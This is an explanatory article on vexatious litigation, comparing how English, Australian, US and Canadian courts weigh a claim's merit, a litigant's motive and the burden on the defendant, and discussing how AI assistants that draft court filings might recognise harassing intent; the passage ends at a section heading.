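# Detecting harassing intent in requests for litigation help from AI assistants

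## What is vexatious litigation, and why do AI assistants now have to think about it?

Vexatious litigation is litigation that a court finds to be persistently baseless, harassing, or both. The exact test differs by jurisdiction. Much of the subject concerns self-represented litigants, people who conduct a court case without a lawyer ("pro se" in United States sources). Since about 2023, these litigants have been able to get help from general AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which will draft a complaint, motion or appeal in minutes for anyone who can describe a grievance.

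Suppose two people ask an AI assistant to draft a complaint against the same former landlord, who kept each tenant's $1,800 deposit, citing carpet damage. Neither tenant took photographs, but each has a text message in which the landlord wrote that the apartment looked fine. The first tenant wants her $1,800 back and would settle for $1,200. The second has given up on the money and does not much care who wins. He wants the landlord to spend a year paying a lawyer. The two complaints could match almost word for word, because a complaint states the facts and the remedy sought, but not why the plaintiff wants it.

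The second tenant has harassing intent, meaning that he aims to harm or wear down an opponent through the burden of the proceedings, whatever their outcome. The first has a weak claim, one that is likely to fail but is brought by someone who wants the remedy sought. A baseless claim (many sources write "frivolous") is one that no reasonable litigant could expect to win on the facts and the law. Neither tenant's claim is baseless, because a judge might believe the text message, even though a single message is weak evidence.

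Merit and motive are separate questions, and all four combinations occur.

| | Good claim | Poor claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants the remedy** | A tenant sues for her deposit with a move-out checklist on which the landlord noted no damage. | The first tenant sues with her one text message. |
| **Wants the burden** | A tenant with the same clean checklist refuses an offer of the full deposit, because he wants the landlord to pay a lawyer through to trial. | A tenant whose landlord returned the whole deposit sues for it anyway, to make him hire a lawyer. |

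A sincere claim can be baseless, as when a tenant believes a website's account of a law that does not exist, and a harasser whose claim meets the legal requirements will probably win. Everyday descriptions of vexatious litigation tend not to separate whether a claim has merit from whether the person filing it means to harass. Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*, for instance, describes vexatious litigants as people who file several "meritless or harassing" lawsuits in a short time, which covers both people who stubbornly believe in their baseless claims and people who sue out of spite.

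### The course of a civil case

A civil case begins with a complaint, which states who is suing whom, why the court may hear the case, what happened and what the plaintiff wants. AI assistants can draft usable complaints. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) gives the example of an Arkansas homeowner who paid a contractor $25,000 to remodel a bathroom, which he never did. She types a few sentences into an assistant and gets back a petition that she could file after minor changes. Once the landlord in the deposit case receives the complaint, he has to respond or risk losing by default, so it burdens him before any judge has looked at it.

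During a case, either side may file motions, which ask the judge for an order, such as one granting more time or making the other side hand over a document. The opponent can normally respond, and the judge has to rule. An AI assistant can draft the motion, the response and the reply to that response. Judge Wilson, who sits in a Washington state court, told Law360 that she used to see one or two motions from an unrepresented litigant, and that "now they can file 10 motions in 20 minutes."

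The defendant usually responds first with a motion to dismiss, asking the judge to end the case early, often on the ground that the plaintiff would have no right to a remedy even if every fact in the complaint were true. The plaintiff may ask an AI assistant to write the opposition, with mixed results. Judge Wendy Beetlestone, chief judge of a federal district in Pennsylvania, said that plaintiffs who file such papers sometimes end up explaining why their own case should fail, because they cannot tell a good argument from a bad one.

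If the judge grants the motion, the case may be dismissed without prejudice, which lets the plaintiff fix the problem and file again, or with prejudice, which bars the plaintiff from bringing the same claim again. An assistant asked to "redo my complaint" needs to know which happened, and the user may not know or may not mention it. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* describes how Donald Sauve, who lives in Minnesota, got divorced and then brought a suit against a state judge, his former wife and the lawyer who had represented her. A federal court dismissed his handwritten complaint within a month for lack of jurisdiction, a defect that ordinarily does not bar a new suit in a proper court. Three months later he filed a typed complaint, prepared with ChatGPT and Claude, along with 50 further documents. The judge dismissed that complaint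 too, in a 14-page ruling. The account doesn't establish that Sauve wanted anything other than the damages he asked for.

Many cases end in settlement, an agreement in which the defendant typically pays something and the plaintiff gives up the claim. An assistant can draft the demand letter, explain an offer or point out what the plaintiff would be signing away. Otherwise the court enters a judgment, its final decision on the claims, either after a trial or earlier, based on written filings. An assistant can explain what the judgment requires and the deadline for challenging it. The loser may then appeal, asking a higher court to correct an error. The higher court ordinarily works from the lower court's record rather than holding a second trial. Assistants draft notices of appeal and briefs, but a good brief depends on that record, and the user may have shared only the part he is angry about.

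### What changed in the federal courts

The best-known evidence that AI assistants have changed who sues is *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), by two doctoral students in the United States. The study matched more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from fiscal years 2005 to 2026, excluding prisoners' cases, to 46 million docket entries, the lines in a court's log of each case. The paper is a working draft from March 2026 and has not yet been peer-reviewed.

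For nearly two decades, self-represented cases made up about 11% of the total. The share was still 11.4% in fiscal year 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023 to 41,490 in 2025. In a second federal database that Shah and Levy used, the share was higher but grew by about the same amount, from roughly 14% to 19.9%. Almost all of the growth came from plaintiffs, whose number nearly doubled, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. The growth was mainly in the kinds of cases where people had often gone without lawyers before, such as civil rights and foreclosure, with hardly any in patent or product liability cases.

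By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were also generating 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before capable AI arrived. Most of that increase came from the larger number of cases, but the average per case rose 38%, from 16.9 entries to 23.3. Docket entries include defendants' responses and judges' orders as well as plaintiffs' motions, and entries per case also rose 23% when both sides had lawyers. Cases took as long to finish as before, and outcomes changed little. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before and 63% after, and outright wins stayed under 1%.

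Shah and Levy used a commercial detector called Pangram to look for AI-generated text in 1,600 randomly chosen complaints, 200 for each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, then 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The 18% figure is based on only 36 flagged documents, and it combines complaints by lawyers, who are over-represented in the sample, with those by self-represented litigants. If self-represented litigants use AI more than lawyers do, their own rate is higher than 18%.

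Shah and Levy rightly call their study descriptive. Everyone got access to the same models at the same time, so there were no unaffected courts to compare with, only earlier years. They write that they do not claim to have identified a causal effect, but their conclusion calls the increase "technology-driven."

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (July 2026) disputes that step. Household debt and late payments rose over the same years, and people who fall behind get sued and cannot afford lawyers. Federal agencies that used to bring cases on the public's behalf pulled back in 2025, which left individuals to sue for themselves. Self-represented filings also grew after the 2008 financial crisis, when chatbots could not have been the cause. Georgetown Law reads Shah and Levy's own data as showing a 42% rise between 2008 and 2012. Jason Tashea of the National Center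 for State Courts, who makes much the same case in Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, cites official figures that show a rise of nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013. The two figures differ widely, but on either one, economic hardship can increase self-represented filings without AI.

Some of this fits the data poorly. The growth was in plaintiffs, but people sued by a bank over credit card debt are defendants. The retreat of the federal agencies may well have added to the large jump in 2025, but the self-represented share had already reached 14.5% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, before that administration took office. Hardship can also produce plaintiffs, through lost jobs and foreclosures, and the kinds of cases that grew are ones that poorer people bring. Comparing case types that already had many self-represented litigants with those that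 had few therefore cannot separate the effect of easier drafting from that of financial hardship.

The response's criticism of the detector is weaker. It points out that such tools misfire on unfamiliar kinds of text and on the writing of non-native English speakers, and that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite did not include legal documents. But the detector flagged only one of their 800 complaints from before 2023, which is fair evidence that false alarms are rare, at least for the lawyer-heavy mix they drew. It could still miss AI-written complaints, since light paraphrasing can defeat a detector, and the true share would then be higher. State courts, which hear over 90% of cases, may see more AI-drafted lawsuits than federal courts. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers, who adjusted their detection method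 for legal writing, found signs of AI in more than a third of this year's civil suits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases.

There is good evidence that AI drafting has grown. It is plausible but unproven that AI also brought in people who would otherwise not have gone to court. Shah and Levy did not measure motive, and a rise in filings can consist entirely of sincere claims. Their most extreme district is Vermont, where self-represented cases went from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal year 2024. Nearly all the new cases asked the court to make the federal immigration agency decide an overdue application. Online guides had told applicants to draft the petition with an AI tool and file it in Vermont, where the court was fast. Each petitioner had a real application pending and wanted an answer, though the surge must have looked like an attack to the agency's lawyers.

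### What drafting used to cost

Shah and Levy explain the growth with a small model of the decision to sue. A person files without a lawyer if the expected payoff from the case is at least as large as the cost of the effort:

E[Y(e)] − c(e) ≥ 0

Here e is the effort the person puts in, Y is the payoff from that effort, and c is the cost of the effort. An AI assistant lowers c and also raises what an hour of effort produces, so people whose net payoff from suing was just below zero now find it worth suing.

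The model concerns payoffs from the case itself, but the inequality applies to any benefit a plaintiff cares about. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the first of the two tenants has a 30% chance of recovering $1,800, which is worth $540 to her. The second has nearly given up on the money, but he would pay $540 to see the landlord stuck with legal bills. The filing fee is $200, and a complaint takes 20 hours of evening work, which each tenant values at $20 an hour. Suing would therefore cost each of them $600, so neither sues. If an AI assistant cuts the drafting to four hours, the cost falls to $280 and both sue.

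After the complaint, the two tenants have different reasons to keep filing. The first gains from another motion only if it improves her chance of getting paid, and she will quickly run out of useful ones. The second gains whenever the landlord has to answer a motion. When each motion took a weekend to write, fatigue limited how many he could file. Now that an AI assistant can draft one in two minutes, the main limit is how many the judge will tolerate.

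The money, time and writing skill that lawsuits used to require were never a good test of sincerity. These requirements stopped people who were poor, busy or bad at writing, whatever they wanted from the court. Lawyers could also turn away bad cases, but they turned away cases for other reasons as well. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager who believed that four universities had rejected his son because of his race, told Law360 that he approached about 80 lawyers and legal organizations and none took the case. Some did not want to fight institutions with far greater resources. He and his son drafted the suits with AI and have since partly defeated a motion to dismiss. Arbel (2025), a law professor at the University of Alabama, has litigants like the Zhongs in mind when he treats cheap legal drafting as a gain in access to justice that courts must now find a way to absorb.

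There are also signs of the less welcome kind of growth. Or Cohen-Sasson calls the lost effort a "friction filter" in *The New Pro Se* (2026), which found that judges dismiss AI-flagged complaints more often than others, though these come disproportionately from first-time filers. It also found that official lists of vexatious litigants in several states are growing faster than in 2022. Shah and Levy's preliminary result, based only on matching surnames, is that people who had already sued without a lawyer now do so more often, but that this effect is small compared with the arrival of new litigants.

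When a person has no lawyer, an AI assistant may provide the only review their complaint gets before they file it. A judge who later suspects harassment can read the defendant's answer and look up the plaintiff's earlier cases. The assistant has only one side's account, which may be only a paragraph long, and has to respond at once. The insurer Nippon Life has sued OpenAI over a self-represented opponent's use of ChatGPT, so a court already faces the question of whether an assistant's maker should be held responsible for the litigation that follows.

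## How do courts decide that a lawsuit is meant to harass?

Plaintiffs rarely admit that they are suing to harass someone, so courts' tests rely on three things: whether the claim has any basis (merit), what the plaintiff wants from the case (motive) and what the case does to the defendant (effect). Courts combine these in different ways, and under some tests a judge can call a lawsuit vexatious without deciding what the plaintiff wanted. A judge may respond by throwing out one claim, penalising one motion, or imposing a filing restriction, which bars the person from filing new cases or motions without permission.

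### Tests of merit, motive and effect

In England the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, can ask the High Court to restrict anyone who has "habitually and persistently and without any reasonable ground" brought vexatious proceedings. Lord Bingham, then the Lord Chief Justice, explained what "vexatious" means in *Attorney General v Barker* (2000). A vexatious proceeding has little or no basis in law. Its effect, "whatever the intention of the proceeding may be", is to burden the defendant out of all proportion to anything the plaintiff is likely to gain. It is also an abuse of process, which in England covers any use of the courts that differs significantly from the ordinary and proper one. (In the United States the phrase names a civil wrong with narrower rules.)

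Courts mainly consider whether the lawsuit has merit and what effect it has. Motive can matter when a judge considers abuse of process, which includes using a court for the wrong purpose, but a judge can also find abuse in how a person uses the court. Bingham accepted that Barker had brought vexatious proceedings but refused to restrict him because he had not done so habitually and no further suits were expected.

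English judges have not settled whether a proceeding must meet all three parts of the definition to be vexatious. In the High Court case *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v Benjamin Gray* (2024), the Attorney General's lawyer argued that it need not. The judges doubted this because Bingham had described a single hallmark and joined its parts with "and". They did not have to answer the question to decide the case. If all three parts are required, a claim with a sound legal basis cannot be vexatious under this law, even if the person bringing it acts out of spite.

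The High Court applied the test to a long record of litigation in *Attorney General v Lawal* (2004). Lawal had started at least 15 sets of proceedings since 1996, many against a former employer and his local council. When the council sued him over a debt of £36.96, he responded with a counterclaim and at least 16 applications, some asking the judge to commit council members for contempt. He also sought judicial review of a benefits decision that had gone his way. He gave some direct evidence of motive when, under cross-examination about a dispute over an earpiece at work, he called it "an entrapment" and said that his employers "fell into the trap". The judges did not need that remark to restrict him, because they relied on how he had litigated over the years. They did so although he had won one discrimination claim worth about £14,850 and the House of Lords had vindicated him on two points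 of law.

Motive counts for more in New South Wales. In *Attorney-General v Wentworth* (1988), Justice Roden gave three alternative grounds for calling a proceeding vexatious, none of which depends on its effect on the defendant. A proceeding is vexatious if someone brings it to annoy or embarrass the defendant, if someone brings it for a collateral purpose and not to have the court decide the issues, or if it is so obviously groundless as to be hopeless, whatever the motive.

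*Vexatious proceedings*, the Judicial Commission of NSW's guide for judges, explains that the Vexatious Proceedings Act 2008 has since replaced the provision that Roden applied. Under the newer Australian definition, which the Federal Court of Australia has also applied, either a bad purpose or a lack of reasonable grounds is still enough to make a case vexatious. The definition now also covers cases conducted so as to harass, delay or cause detriment, so a case that was sound when it began can become vexatious later.

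United States federal courts judge individual papers under Rule 11(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who files a complaint or motion, with or without a lawyer, certifies several things about it after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances. One is that the paper has no improper purpose, meaning an aim that court procedure does not exist to serve, such as harassment, unnecessary delay or needless cost. Another is that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the legal claims. A paper can therefore break the rule because its purpose is improper or because it lacks merit. Its effect on the opponent may be evidence of purpose but does not itself break the rule.

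The rule applies to each paper separately, so a judge can penalise a motion filed only to run up costs while letting the rest of the case continue. Florida Justice's *FRCP 11 sanctions* explains that a party who wants a penalty must serve the request on the other side 21 days before filing it with the court, which gives the other side time to withdraw or correct the paper.

The wording of Rule 11 would let a judge punish a well-founded complaint because the plaintiff filed it out of spite. Some courts have been reluctant to go that far. In *Sussman v. Bank of Israel* (1995), a federal appeals court in New York held that courts should not penalize a party for seeking relief that the law supports merely because one of the party's several purposes was improper.

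### Merit first, motive second

In antitrust law, the US Supreme Court turned that reluctance into a fixed order of questions. Columbia Pictures and other film studios had sued a Palm Springs resort hotel for copyright infringement because it rented videodiscs to guests to watch in their rooms. The studios lost. The hotel's owners argued that the suit was a sham meant to hurt a competitor, and that the studios had broken antitrust law by bringing it.

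In *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that a court must first decide whether a lawsuit was objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win. The court may examine the plaintiff's motive only if the suit was baseless. It then considers whether the plaintiff meant to hurt a competitor through the process of litigation rather than its outcome, which is harassing intent in a commercial setting. The film studios that had sued in this case had probable cause, so the Court did not reach their motive.

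In the earlier example, a tenant with a clean checklist refuses the full deposit out of spite. A judge who considers merit first needs only the checklist. If the judge considers motive first, a landlord with no defence on the deposit can use the tenant's dislike of him as one. He can demand the tenant's messages, question the tenant about their quarrels, and turn an $1,800 dispute into a long argument about character. Many sincere plaintiffs are angry with the person they sue, so considering motive first would put many of them at risk. Even after checking their claim against the law, they could not know before filing how a judge would interpret their feelings.

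Courts examine a plaintiff's motive only after finding the lawsuit baseless, so a harasser with an arguable claim never has to explain himself. In Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures, Justices Stevens and O'Connor agreed that the studios should win but thought the US Supreme Court's definition of "baseless" was too generous to plaintiffs. Stevens wrote that a lawsuit might be unreasonable even when the plaintiff could expect some success. He cited the appeals judge Richard Posner, who argued that many claims with some legal basis would never repay the cost of litigating them. A plaintiff who brings such a claim anyway may be suing to impose costs on the defendant.

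AI drafting makes Posner's sign less useful because it lowers the cost of suing. The tenant whose only evidence was a text message would have spent more on a lawsuit without an assistant than she could expect to recover, so suing would have suggested that she wanted something besides the money. If an assistant drafts her filings, it is reasonable for her to bring the same weak claim even if she wants only her deposit.

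The four tests can give opposite answers for the same tenant. *Professional Real Estate Investors* is an antitrust case, so its test applies to the deposit dispute in the table only by analogy.

| Test | Has a clean checklist, but wants the landlord to pay a lawyer | Sincerely relies on a law that does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| *Barker* | Not vexatious, if a proceeding must meet every part of the test | Possibly vexatious, if the landlord's burden far exceeds what she could gain |
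| *Wentworth* | Vexatious, if the court finds that he sued to annoy | Vexatious if the claim is hopeless, whatever her motive |
| Rule 11(b) | The complaint is probably safe, but a motion filed only to run up costs is not | A breach, if a reasonable check would have exposed the mistake |
| *Professional Real Estate Investors* | Protected, and the judge never reaches motive | Baseless, but not a sham without a wrongful purpose |

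### Lists of factors

A judge who is considering a filing restriction has to look beyond a single claim, and courts have drawn up lists of factors for this. The best-known list in the United States comes from *Safir v. United States Lines Inc* (1986), decided by the Second Circuit, the New York appeals court that later decided *Sussman*. Marshall Safir's shipping company went bankrupt after larger lines cut their prices in 1965 and 1966 to drive it out of business. His grievance was real, as a federal commission found that the lines had broken the law, and the company's bankruptcy trustee settled with them for about $2.5 million. Safir also won an early ruling that led the government to recover about $1 million in subsidies from some of them.

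Twenty years later, he was on his eleventh federal lawsuit over the same events. He kept reviving claims that courts had rejected. He had tried to block the sale of ships and shares, sought President Nixon's tapes as evidence of a conspiracy against him, and tried to force four of the companies into bankruptcy.

The Second Circuit told judges to consider five factors when predicting whether a person is likely to keep abusing the courts: the person's history of litigation, especially any harassing or duplicative suits; their motive for suing; whether they have a lawyer; whether their suits have caused needless expense or burdened the courts; and whether a lesser penalty would be enough. Safir had not paid the costs a judge had already ordered over the bankruptcy petition, which suggested that another financial penalty would not stop him.

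The list covers merit, motive and effect, but the court's example of a proper motive, "an objective good faith expectation of prevailing", is largely a question about merit. The court also judged motive by merit when it found Safir's attempts to freeze the defendants' assets so plainly meritless that it could see them only as harassment. But Safir believed that he was about to win enormous judgments, which gave him an ordinary reason to stop the defendants from selling their ships. The court accepted that he was convinced he had suffered a wrong that no one had put right, but held that this did not excuse him. The burden he caused and the failure of earlier penalties are good reasons for a restriction, but the hopelessness of his motions is much weaker evidence that he meant to harass anyone.

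The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1069* (2024) has a more specific list for lawsuits that aim to silence people who speak or campaign on public matters, such as journalists. These are often called SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation). To treat a proceeding as abusive under the directive, a court must find that it does not genuinely assert a right, that its main purpose is to prevent, restrict or penalise public participation, and that its claims are unfounded. Member states had until 7 May 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/1069*.

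The directive gives four kinds of evidence for the bad purpose:

- a disproportionate, excessive or unreasonable claim, such as a demand for far too much money
- several proceedings by the same claimant or associated parties about similar matters
- intimidation, harassment or threats by the claimant or the claimant's representatives, before or during the case or in similar cases
- procedural tactics in bad faith, such as deliberate delay, abusive choice of court, or dropping the case at a late stage

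These signs fit the claimants the drafters had in mind, who often have more money and power than the people they sue. A company whose lawyers demand ten million euros over one blog post knows that no court will award it, but a self-represented litigant may demand the same amount with no idea what such claims are worth. A layperson may also file several suits about one matter because he doesn't know that he should have put everything in the first. Threats are better evidence of intent for both groups, because people don't need legal training to know what a threat is.

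### Alberta's growing checklist

The Canadian province of Alberta is an example of what can go wrong when courts rely heavily on such lists. According to ABlawg, the University of Calgary law faculty's blog, the examples of vexatious conduct in Alberta's Judicature Act include persistently doing any of the following: bringing matters that a court has already decided, bringing claims that cannot succeed, suing for improper purposes, failing to pay costs, and misbehaving in court. Judges may add to the list.

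In *Chutskoff v Bonora* (2014), Justice Michalyshyn combined the examples from the Act and from earlier cases into a longer list of signs of vexatious litigation, or indicia. They include claims that grow from one lawsuit to the next, unsupported allegations of conspiracy or fraud, and inflammatory language. Chutskoff was suing lawyers over their handling of an earlier judgment against him, and the judge reviewed his record in two provinces (JSS Barristers, *Chutskoff v Bonora, 2014 ABQB 389*). ABlawg (2015) welcomed the judgment as a helpful review of an area that had produced about 70 cases in five years. ABlawg (2018) later described judges measuring litigants against a "still-expanding list".

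By then Alberta judges were also finding these signs in a single document. In 2018 Associate Chief Justice Rooke reviewed a complaint that a man named Unrau had brought against the national dental examining board. According to Mondaq's *An Alberta Response To The Rise In Vexatious And Abusive Litigation*, Rooke pointed to sweeping allegations of conspiracy, a demand for $5 million and legally impossible claims. He gave Unrau two weeks to respond in writing. Unrau did not, and Rooke struck out the claim in 2019. ABlawg (2019) describes the case as a simple, uncontested matter that Rooke used for a 954-paragraph review of vexatious litigant orders.

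Rooke may well have been right to strike it out. The complaint consisted of bare allegations that gave the defendants nothing to answer, and a judge can reject such a document without judging its author's character. But most of the examples in the Act contain the word "persistently", and one complaint cannot show persistence. The signs Rooke found in it are also common among people who have no lawyer and do not understand why they lost something important to them. Such a person may allege a conspiracy, demand millions, write angrily and then fail to pay costs because he has no money. His situation can explain all four signs, so they are not independent evidence that he means to harass.

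The list also omits facts that make a litigant look less like a harasser, such as having won before, paid earlier costs or accepted a reasonable settlement. Some Canadian judges have gone further and presumed an ulterior motive from the use of certain notorious pseudo-legal theories, such as schemes to escape income tax. But people buy these theories from self-styled gurus, and some of the buyers presumably believe them.

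In *Jonsson v Lymer* (2020), Lymer's opponent applied for a restriction on Lymer under Alberta's Judicature Act. JSS Barristers' *Jonsson v Lymer, 2020 ABCA 167* explains that the judge instead used the court's inherent jurisdiction, its general power to control its own proceedings. The Alberta Court of Appeal held that judges should work within the Act and should not use their general power to impose broader restrictions, because of how much those restrictions limit a person's access to the courts. NSRLP, a Canadian group that supports self-represented litigants and intervened in the appeal, says the decision discouraged Alberta's approach.

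NSRLP was on one side of the case, and the decision is narrower than that suggests. The appeal concerned where the power to restrict litigants comes from and how far it extends, so the decision is better authority against sweeping orders than against using indicia as evidence. *The Vexatious Litigant Order Trilogy* (2021), an article on *Lymer* and its two companion cases, argues that the rulings should not discourage judges from using other tools against abusive litigation. Judges can still use indicia to work out what to examine, but they should not decide a case by the number of indicia present.

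### Safeguards before a filing restriction

Federal courts in the United States guard against that mistake through procedure. Steven De Long claimed that a doctor in San Francisco's public health service had caused his wrongful arrest. He brought at least six federal claims connected with her and her colleagues and won none of them. He also went to jail for contempt after breaking an order to stop harassing her and a co-worker. A federal judge then barred him from filing anything more without permission. In *De Long v. Hennessey* (1990), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set that restriction aside for four reasons, even though it must have looked easy to justify.

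The judge had given De Long no notice and no chance to oppose the order, and had left no adequate record, which should list the cases and motions that made a restriction necessary. The lower court had not found that De Long's filings were frivolous or harassing. It had found only that it lacked jurisdiction over his petitions, and a claim can fail for that reason without being frivolous. Finally, the order covered every filing on any subject, when it should have been limited to the particular abuse. The Ninth Circuit gave an example of a narrower order, which stopped a plaintiff from reopening issues decided in two earlier cases.

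Under a footnote in *De Long*, a judge looking for a pattern of harassment must not assume that similar lawsuits are harassing just because there are several of them. The judge must decide whether they show an intent to harass the defendant or the court. Some states define a vexatious litigant partly by the number of cases lost, but the Ninth Circuit (2012) set aside a federal restriction on a man who met California's definition, because the judge still had to make explicit findings about his filings. In another case, reproduced on FindLaw, a judge gave notice, built a record and made findings before restricting a woman's filings. An appeals court still set the order aside, because it covered any complaint she might file without a lawyer, while her dispute concerned attorney disciplinary proceedings.

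In England, by contrast, the High Court does not reopen old cases when it decides whether to restrict someone from suing. In *Gray*, it treated an earlier judge's finding that a claim was totally without merit, meaning that it had no rational basis for success, as conclusive evidence that the claim was vexatious. If the litigant thought the finding was wrong, he should have appealed it at the time. A restricted litigant can still bring a new case if a judge finds that it has reasonable grounds and is not an abuse.

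Another protection applies much earlier, when a judge first reads a self-represented litigant's complaint. In *Haines v. Kerner* (1972), a lower court had dismissed a complaint that a prisoner wrote himself, without letting him offer evidence. The US Supreme Court reversed, saying that it holds such complaints to "less stringent standards than formal pleadings drafted by lawyers". A judge should look for a workable claim even when the wording is clumsy. This helps sincere litigants whose poor drafting might make their case look weak, but it does not supply facts or law that the claim lacks. It may also help less often when an AI assistant has written the complaint, because polished legal prose can hide how little the signer understands.

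### What an assistant could copy

An AI assistant could assess a claim's merit before the user's motive, as the Supreme Court did in the film studios' case. It can judge merit fairly well on questions of law but badly on questions of fact. It may be able to tell a tenant that the law he relies on does not exist, but it cannot know whether the landlord has photographs of the carpet. It would be safer to treat a claim as baseless only if it fails even on the user's own account, which is close to what a judge does on a motion to dismiss. If the claim survives, a suspicion about motive is a poor reason to refuse to draft the complaint. If it fails, the user should not file it, but the assistant still knows little about why he wants to, and Safir's case is a warning against treating a hopeless argument as proof of spite.

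An assistant usually cannot apply tests of effect, because it does not see the opponent's legal bills or the court's log of the case. It sometimes can, as when a user asks for a sixteenth application over a debt of £36.96. Earlier rulings are more useful. A user may upload a judgment that his last three suits were harassing, or an order that restricts his filings, and the assistant can rely on it as the High Court does, without retrying those cases. But the assistant has to check what the judge found, because a dismissal for lack of jurisdiction, like the first one in Donald Sauve's case, is not a finding of harassment.

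The safeguards in *De Long* are easier to copy than the tests because they take little effort in a conversation. An assistant can tell the user what looks wrong and let him answer before it declines anything. It can point to the sentence or earlier filing that caused the concern, and it can decline one abusive motion while still helping with the rest of the case. It can also read a muddled request the way judges are told to read a muddled complaint under *Haines*, looking for the claim the user might really have.

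But a user can't appeal an assistant's refusal, and the assistant has only the user's word that his answer is true. Lawal made his remark about the trap under cross-examination, after his employers had given their side. In a chat, no one can question the user on the opponent's behalf.

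## What does anger, or a stated wish to punish or bankrupt an opponent, show?

Users often tell an AI assistant why they want to sue, and some will say they hate the defendant when they would never write that in a complaint. Most of what they say is weaker evidence of harassing intent than it looks, because a hostile sentence can express at least four different things.

| What the user expresses | Example | What the user wants from the case |
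|---|---|---|
| Anger | "I'm furious. He lied to my face about that carpet." | Unclear, since the sentence describes only a feeling |
| A wish for vindication | "I want a judge to say that I left that place clean." | An official finding that the user was right |
| A wish to punish through the judgment | "I want the court to make him pay triple so he never does this again." | A penalty, which requires winning |
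| A wish to harm through the cost of the case | "Forget the deposit. I want him paying a lawyer until Christmas." | Expense and worry for the landlord, win or lose |

Only the wish to harm the landlord through the cost of the case is harassing intent. The tenant with one text message could send the other three sentences in one message and still settle for $1,200. She has to win to get her finding or her penalty, but the tenant who wants the landlord to pay a lawyer until Christmas gets what he wants even if he loses.

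Punishment can be a lawful aim. Many US states let a judge order a landlord who kept a deposit in bad faith to pay two or three times the amount. In some other civil cases, a jury may award punitive damages, a sum on top of compensation that punishes the defendant and discourages similar conduct. A user who wants punitive damages is seeking a legal remedy, even if he has no right to them.

"I want them to pay for this" is hard to interpret, because the user may want to get the money back, have the judge impose a penalty, or make the other side suffer through the lawsuit. How angry he sounds doesn't help much, but his next question sometimes does. If he asks how much he can claim, he is probably thinking about the judgment, but if he asks what he can file that the other side will have to answer, he may be thinking about the burden on them.

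A wish to bankrupt someone is ambiguous in the same way, but the amount in dispute can help clarify it. In a suit for $100 million, the judgment alone could bankrupt the defendant. An $1,800 deposit, even tripled, would bankrupt very few landlords, so a tenant who means the word literally must be counting on legal bills to do it. But he may just be exaggerating because he is very angry.

### Spite and the tort of abuse of process

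American courts have had to decide how much spite matters because a person who has been sued can sometimes sue back. One ground is abuse of process, the tort (civil wrong) of using a legal procedure mainly for a purpose it was not designed for. Typical cases resemble extortion. Suppose the second tenant's brother owes the landlord money on an unrelated loan. The tenant summons a dozen of the landlord's business customers as witnesses, though they know nothing about the carpet, and offers to leave them alone if the landlord forgives the loan. Courts let parties summon witnesses to get evidence, but the tenant is using that power to get his brother's loan forgiven, which the judge in his case could never order.

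The standard definition of abuse of process comes from section 682 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law on civil wrongs written by lawyers, judges and professors at the American Law Institute. It covers anyone who uses a legal process against another person "primarily" for a purpose it was not designed for. In comment b, which the Connecticut Supreme Court quoted in *Mozzochi v. Beck* (1987), the drafters explained that they chose the word "primarily" to exclude a person who uses a process for its intended purpose with "an incidental motive of spite". For example, a tenant who sues to recover her deposit does not commit abuse of process just because she also enjoys the thought of upsetting her landlord.

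Other states have similar rules. New Mexico's standard jury instruction, *Malicious abuse of process; illegitimate motive* (2009), requires an illegitimate primary purpose and adds that ill will or spite "is not enough". vLex's *Improper Purpose as a Primary Motivation* says that under Arizona law, a party who uses a procedure for its authorised purpose is not liable even if his motive is bad.

New York judges also require a misuse of the procedure itself. New York Appellate Digest summarises a 2017 ruling that a plaintiff must prove three things: properly issued process, an intent to do harm without excuse or justification, and a perverted use of the process to reach some collateral goal. Merely starting a lawsuit is not abuse of process. The second tenant could therefore file his complaint and announce that he is suing to make the landlord miserable without committing this tort in New York.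 vLex's *Abuse of Process* explains that Connecticut treats starting a suit without legal justification as a separate wrong, called vexatious suit, and reserves abuse of process for what a party does with the procedure afterwards.

Hostility alone is not enough for malicious prosecution either, though a passage in the older Restatement may seem to suggest otherwise. The passage, which a California appeals court quoted in *Friedrich v. Ormanzhi* (2017), lists the main improper purposes for a civil suit, including suing "primarily because of hostility or ill will" and suing to force a settlement unrelated to the merits. But in this separate tort, the person suing back must also show that the original suit lacked probable cause. The film studios' case similarly considers merit first and motive second.

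These rules settle when spite makes a lawsuit wrongful. Whether a person's words can be evidence of his purpose is a separate question, and courts more readily accept that they can. In an abuse of process case before the California Supreme Court, Justice Grodin wrote that a party's statements in settlement talks could be used to show motive, although state law protects people from liability for what they say during litigation. If a man offers to drop his suit over a fence provided his neighbour sells him the house, the offer is good evidence of the suit's purpose, even when made in a friendly tone.

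An assistant can take a user's stated purpose seriously even when the filing would not amount to a tort such as abuse of process. Judges keep that tort narrow partly because they don't want every losing plaintiff to face a second lawsuit. A motion can violate Rule 11(b) without giving the opponent any right to damages.

### A wish to bring down Gawker

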